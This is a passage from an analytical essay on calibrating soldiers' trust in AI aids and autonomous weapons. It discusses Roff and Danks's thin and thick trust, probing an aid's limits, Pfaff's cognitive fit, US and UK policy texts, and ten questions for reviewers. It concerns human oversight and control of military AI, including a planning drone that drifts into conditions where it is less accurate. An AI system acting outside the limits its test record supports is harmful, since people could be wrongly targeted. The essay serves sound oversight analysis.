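Even when an aid adjusts to its crew, the crew still has to decide whether to accept the next label, and the aid can adjust in the wrong direction. A trainee who is right 55% of the time would disagree with the aid on nearly half the vehicles in clear view, and the aid would be right in about 94% of those cases. If the aid left such vehicles to him, their cooperation might feel smooth while their results got worse, and somebody would still have to find out what the vehicles were to detect the decline. Armies also have reasons to limit responsivity,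 since a gunner can't negotiate the rules of engagement with an aid, and testers can't easily certify an aid that behaves differently for every crew.

It is therefore sensible to require responsivity of designers, but this doesn't replace comparing users' trust with the aid's capability. If an aid adjusts to its users, testers would have to make that comparison more than once for each crew.

### Weapons that adapt

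Roff and Danks (2018) pose a more serious challenge in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that soldiers currently have no way to develop the trust that weapons require when they select their own targets and make their own plans.

Their argument starts with two kinds of trust, which they call thin and thick in slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Thin trust means knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, and it is all soldiers need with ordinary equipment. Thick trust means knowing why a comrade acts as he does. Soldiers need it in one another because training can't cover every situation they will face together.

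An autonomous weapon may do new things even in familiar conditions, so soldiers can't predict it well enough for thin trust. It has no human beliefs or desires, and soldiers are unlikely to understand whatever it has instead, so they can't have thick trust in it either. Armed forces don't currently buy weapons or train with them in ways that would give soldiers that understanding. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy means less trust.

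If a weapon's record doesn't tell soldiers what the weapon will do next, calibrating trust to that record is of little use. But this argument depends on what soldiers need to predict. In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview in Increment, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it would move through the room or what it would consider hostile. A commander can accept not knowing the robot's path, as he does with soldiers, but he can't accept not knowing whom it will shoot. Testers can still measure how often it picks the wrong person in stated conditions without predicting each action.

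The argument is stronger when a weapon's planning changes the conditions it meets. Suppose a drone carries the imaginary aid and chooses its own route. Its labels are right 82.5% of the time on the makers' mix of conditions. If its planning software routes it through snowy valleys to hide it from radar, it might meet the January mix, where the labels are right only 65% of the time. A test on a fixed route would not reveal this drop in accuracy. A commander could avoid the problem by forbidding the drone to fire in snow, but this would reduce its autonomy.

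In their slides, Roff and Danks distinguish planning from learning, which matters for testing. Testers can retest a weapon with fixed software before each mission, even if it makes elaborate plans. A weapon that keeps learning during missions may come to behave differently than it did when they tested it.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, argues that unpredictability should affect how, when and where armed forces use such weapons but doesn't justify a blanket conclusion about them. It also argues that nobody can assess a weapon's reliability without considering who is using it and in what context. On this view, soldiers might be justified in trusting a weapon in open desert but not in a town.

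Thick trust can also make people overconfident in a system. In a study by Vafa and colleagues, volunteers used a language model's answer to one question to predict its answer to another, and became more confident in it on the very questions it got wrong. A soldier who believed a weapon valued civilian life might likewise expect restraint in a situation it was never trained for.

Roff and Danks suggest that each autonomous weapon could have a specialised handler, as military animals do, and could train with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. They also suggest changing how armed forces develop and buy weapons so that everyone understands them. People already work closely with military animals, which don't reason as they do. But a software update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight, unlike a dog's, and testers can run a copy of the weapon's software thousands of times.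 A handler's experience should therefore add to the test record rather than replace it.

Armed forces are also far from being able to certify thick trust. US Army researchers collected data from 114 soldiers for the project described in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. Among other things, they asked whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy". When they analysed the answers from three of the data-collection events, they found separate groupings for whether a device worked and followed the plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier, plus a fourth that made little sense. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust.

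Danks wants a person to decide before each mission whether to launch the weapon, because it may be impossible to recall afterwards. He thinks engineers are good at making systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that the systems aren't necessarily good at recognising when the context has changed. The person therefore needs an accurate expectation of how the weapon will perform on that mission. Roff and Danks's argument limits the missions for which anyone can have such an expectation, but the person still needs one.

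### Probing an aid's limits

The psychologist Robert Hoffman and his colleagues proposed in 2013 that operators use active exploration, probing an automated system to learn where it stops working.

The case for letting crews test a system themselves is that they often meet new conditions before testers do. A crew could drive its own trucks past the camera at several angles, cover them with netting, and try again at dusk. A staff officer using a language model to plan a convoy's route could tell it that a bridge was down and check whether it still recommended the road across that bridge.

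A few well-chosen tests can reveal a large fault, even though they can't measure accuracy precisely. Suppose a crew tests the aid on ten captured vehicles in the new camouflage and decides to stop following it on that pattern if it mislabels four or more. The aid is right only 40% of the time against the pattern, so the crew has about a 95% chance of seeing at least four errors. If the camouflage made no difference and the aid were right 95% of the time, the chance would be about one in 1,000.

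A crew can test the paint only if it already suspects it, and armies rarely have ten captured vehicles to spare. Deliberate tricks can also lower a crew's trust too far, as can staged failures in training. The crew should record results separately for each condition and exclude results from such tricks when estimating everyday reliability.

One probe is sometimes enough to test a fixed-rule aid, but a learned aid may fail on one truck under camouflage netting and succeed on the next, so the crew needs to repeat each probe on different vehicles.

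Active exploration is compatible with calibration because it helps a crew find out how much it should trust the system. A reviewer can require both by asking to see a record of the crew's probes and what it changed as a result.

### The fit of the whole team

Probing is harder when nobody can say what the right answer would have been. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) accepts reliability as a standard for aids that classify vehicles. Operators can, at least in principle, find out whether a label was right, and the makers can retrain the aid if it wasn't. He thinks the standard works badly for aids that write plans or predict an enemy's intentions. The best available plan may still fail, and another may succeed for bad reasons.

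Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between *puzzles*, which have a right answer, and *mysteries*, which have no objectively correct solution. More data and computing power can often improve solutions to puzzles. For mysteries, he proposes that commanders judge the *cognitive fit* between the whole human-machine team and its environment.

He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is how accurately and clearly the team's picture shows what matters, without taking too much effort. Inferential fit is how plausible the team's explanations are and how well they suit the situation and guide action. Adaptive fit is how well those explanations support timely decisions, and how well feedback leads the team to revise its view. Commanders would judge all three in every round of decisions and watch for signs that the team's understanding was diverging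 from events.

In the convoy example, a reviewer would ask whether the staff know about the patrol's report of a broken bridge, whether anyone connects it with the proposed road, and how quickly the plan changes when the first driver reports water ahead. These questions could expose a failure that a test of the language model alone would miss, such as an officer who never passes on the patrol's report.

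Pfaff gives no scale or pass mark for calibration, so a manufacturer and a sceptic could watch the same exercise and disagree about whether trust was well calibrated. He compares a commander's trust with a predator's trust in its senses, and notes that a predator need only catch enough prey to survive. An army can't judge a targeting team only by whether it succeeds often enough, because a wrong strike kills people outside the team, whereas a predator that misses goes hungry itself.

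Many predictions about the enemy can also be scored later. Suppose that on 100 occasions a model gives a 70% chance that an enemy unit will move within a day, and the unit moves on 50 of them. The army can then tell that the model was too confident, even though nobody knew the enemy's intentions when it made the forecasts. Plans are harder to score because the army carries out only one and never learns how the others would have gone. Forecasts are also harder to score when acting on them changes what the enemy does.

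Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and lose their skills. Attention would have to fall very far for a more reliable aid to lead to more errors. If a crew catches only one error in ten from an aid that is right 99% of the time, 0.9% of the labels will still be wrong after checking. To do better with an aid that is right 90% of the time, the crew would have to catch more than 91% of its errors. The warning about lost skills is more convincing, since a crew may one day have to work without the aid.

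A reviewer could use Pfaff's three kinds of fit to decide what to observe in a planning exercise. Where the aid makes predictions that can be checked against events, the reviewer should still ask for a score.

### What official texts require

American writing on military AI often asks for *justified confidence*. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, used the phrase in its 2021 final report. Justified confidence rests on evidence, but it may not match the aid's capability. The analyst who expects 88 labels in 100 to be right on every vehicle outside snow has good evidence for that figure, but he is far too confident about the camouflaged ones. A gunner who dislikes the camouflage paint and correctly guesses that the aid is right 40% of the time against it is calibrated, but he has no evidence for his figure.

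The US defence department's 2022 plan for responsible AI came closer to calibration. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* says the plan called for training, real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and user feedback to ensure that AI was both trusted and trustworthy. This goal still leaves out justified distrust, because a crew that rejects a bad aid is well calibrated even though the aid is neither trusted nor trustworthy.

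Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because it concerns weapons, it may not cover an aid that only labels pictures. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the update. A reviewer should check which version applies before relying on the 2023 wording.

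The memorandum mostly concerns the machines. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders a curriculum to teach staff about AI's capabilities and limitations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This makes careful review inside the armed forces more important.

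American targeting doctrine is changing too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The revision also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, according to a summary by Mail.ru, a Russian news site. If people move from starting actions to monitoring them, a reviewer will need evidence that they notice errors and can stop an action in time.

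In the US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, governments endorsed training for people who use military AI or approve its use. The training should help them understand what a system can and can't do, judge when to use it, and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it mentions over-reliance but not disuse. A course that taught soldiers to reject every label an AI system produced would meet the declaration's aim of reducing automation bias but would increase disuse.

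| Wording | Status in October 2026 | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified confidence | A commission's advice | Test results for this task and these conditions, and proof that the people relying on the aid know them |
| Appropriate human judgement | 2023 directive, with an update ordered; unclear whether issued | Enough time and information for each decision, the authority to refuse, and a record of sound refusals |
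| Training against automation bias | Political commitment, not law | A trial showing that trained crews follow fewer wrong labels without rejecting more right ones |

Records from the aid can help a reviewer assess human judgement. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems can make decisions easier to trace than human memory does, by recording the information considered and the options rejected. But a record that an officer opened a file and approved a target eight seconds later doesn't show that he thought about the decision. The reviewer should compare the time recorded with the time a proper check takes.

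British guidance combines several of these demands. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a teaching card produced with the UK's defence research laboratory, describes the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024. JSP 936 requires suitably qualified people and assessment throughout a system's life, and it emphasises designs that operators can understand. A unit could formally comply with all of this without measuring whether its crews trust the aid too much or too little.

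Officials also increasingly want systems to prove themselves in use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt, which aims to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, want to use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand. Such results can show that a unit and its machines succeeded together, but not whether the unit could tell the machines' good output from bad.

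An army might require more than trust within the crew. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, observes that AI developers usually talk about appropriate trust, while lawyers talk about appropriate control. A crew can know exactly how reliable an aid is and still be unable to stop it. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) notes that armed forces also need the public's trust and allies need confidence in each other's technology. A crew's calibration score can't show whether the crew has control or whether the public and allies have that confidence, so a reviewer shouldn't treat a good score as approval of an operation.

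### Questions for anyone who claims that trust is calibrated

A reviewer should require calibrated trust for an aid like the vehicle classifier, where someone can establish the right answers. For a planning aid, the reviewer should also ask for scored forecasts and evidence of how the staff deals with errors, and for a weapon that adapts, for limits within which its test record still applies. Whichever aid the claim concerns, these questions will help to test it:

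1. Which task, conditions and software version does the claim cover? An answer that covers "the system" is too broad.
2. How often was the aid right in each condition, over how many independent trials, and how did the testers establish the truth?
3. What accuracy did the crew expect for each kind of label, and did they say so before seeing the results?
4. How accurate is the crew without the aid, on the same cases?
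5. Which conditions that affect the aid can the crew recognise in the field, and which can't they?
6. When the crew and the aid disagreed, how often did the crew follow the one more likely to be right?
7. Did the aid make the errors in the test, or did the testers insert them?
8. How much time did the crew have for each decision, how serious were the consequences of each kind of error, and could the crew refuse the aid's advice?
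9. What has changed since the test, and how would the crew learn that the aid had become less reliable?
10. What result would have led the testers to say that the crew's trust was not calibrated? If they had not decided this beforehand, the reviewer should ask for a new test.
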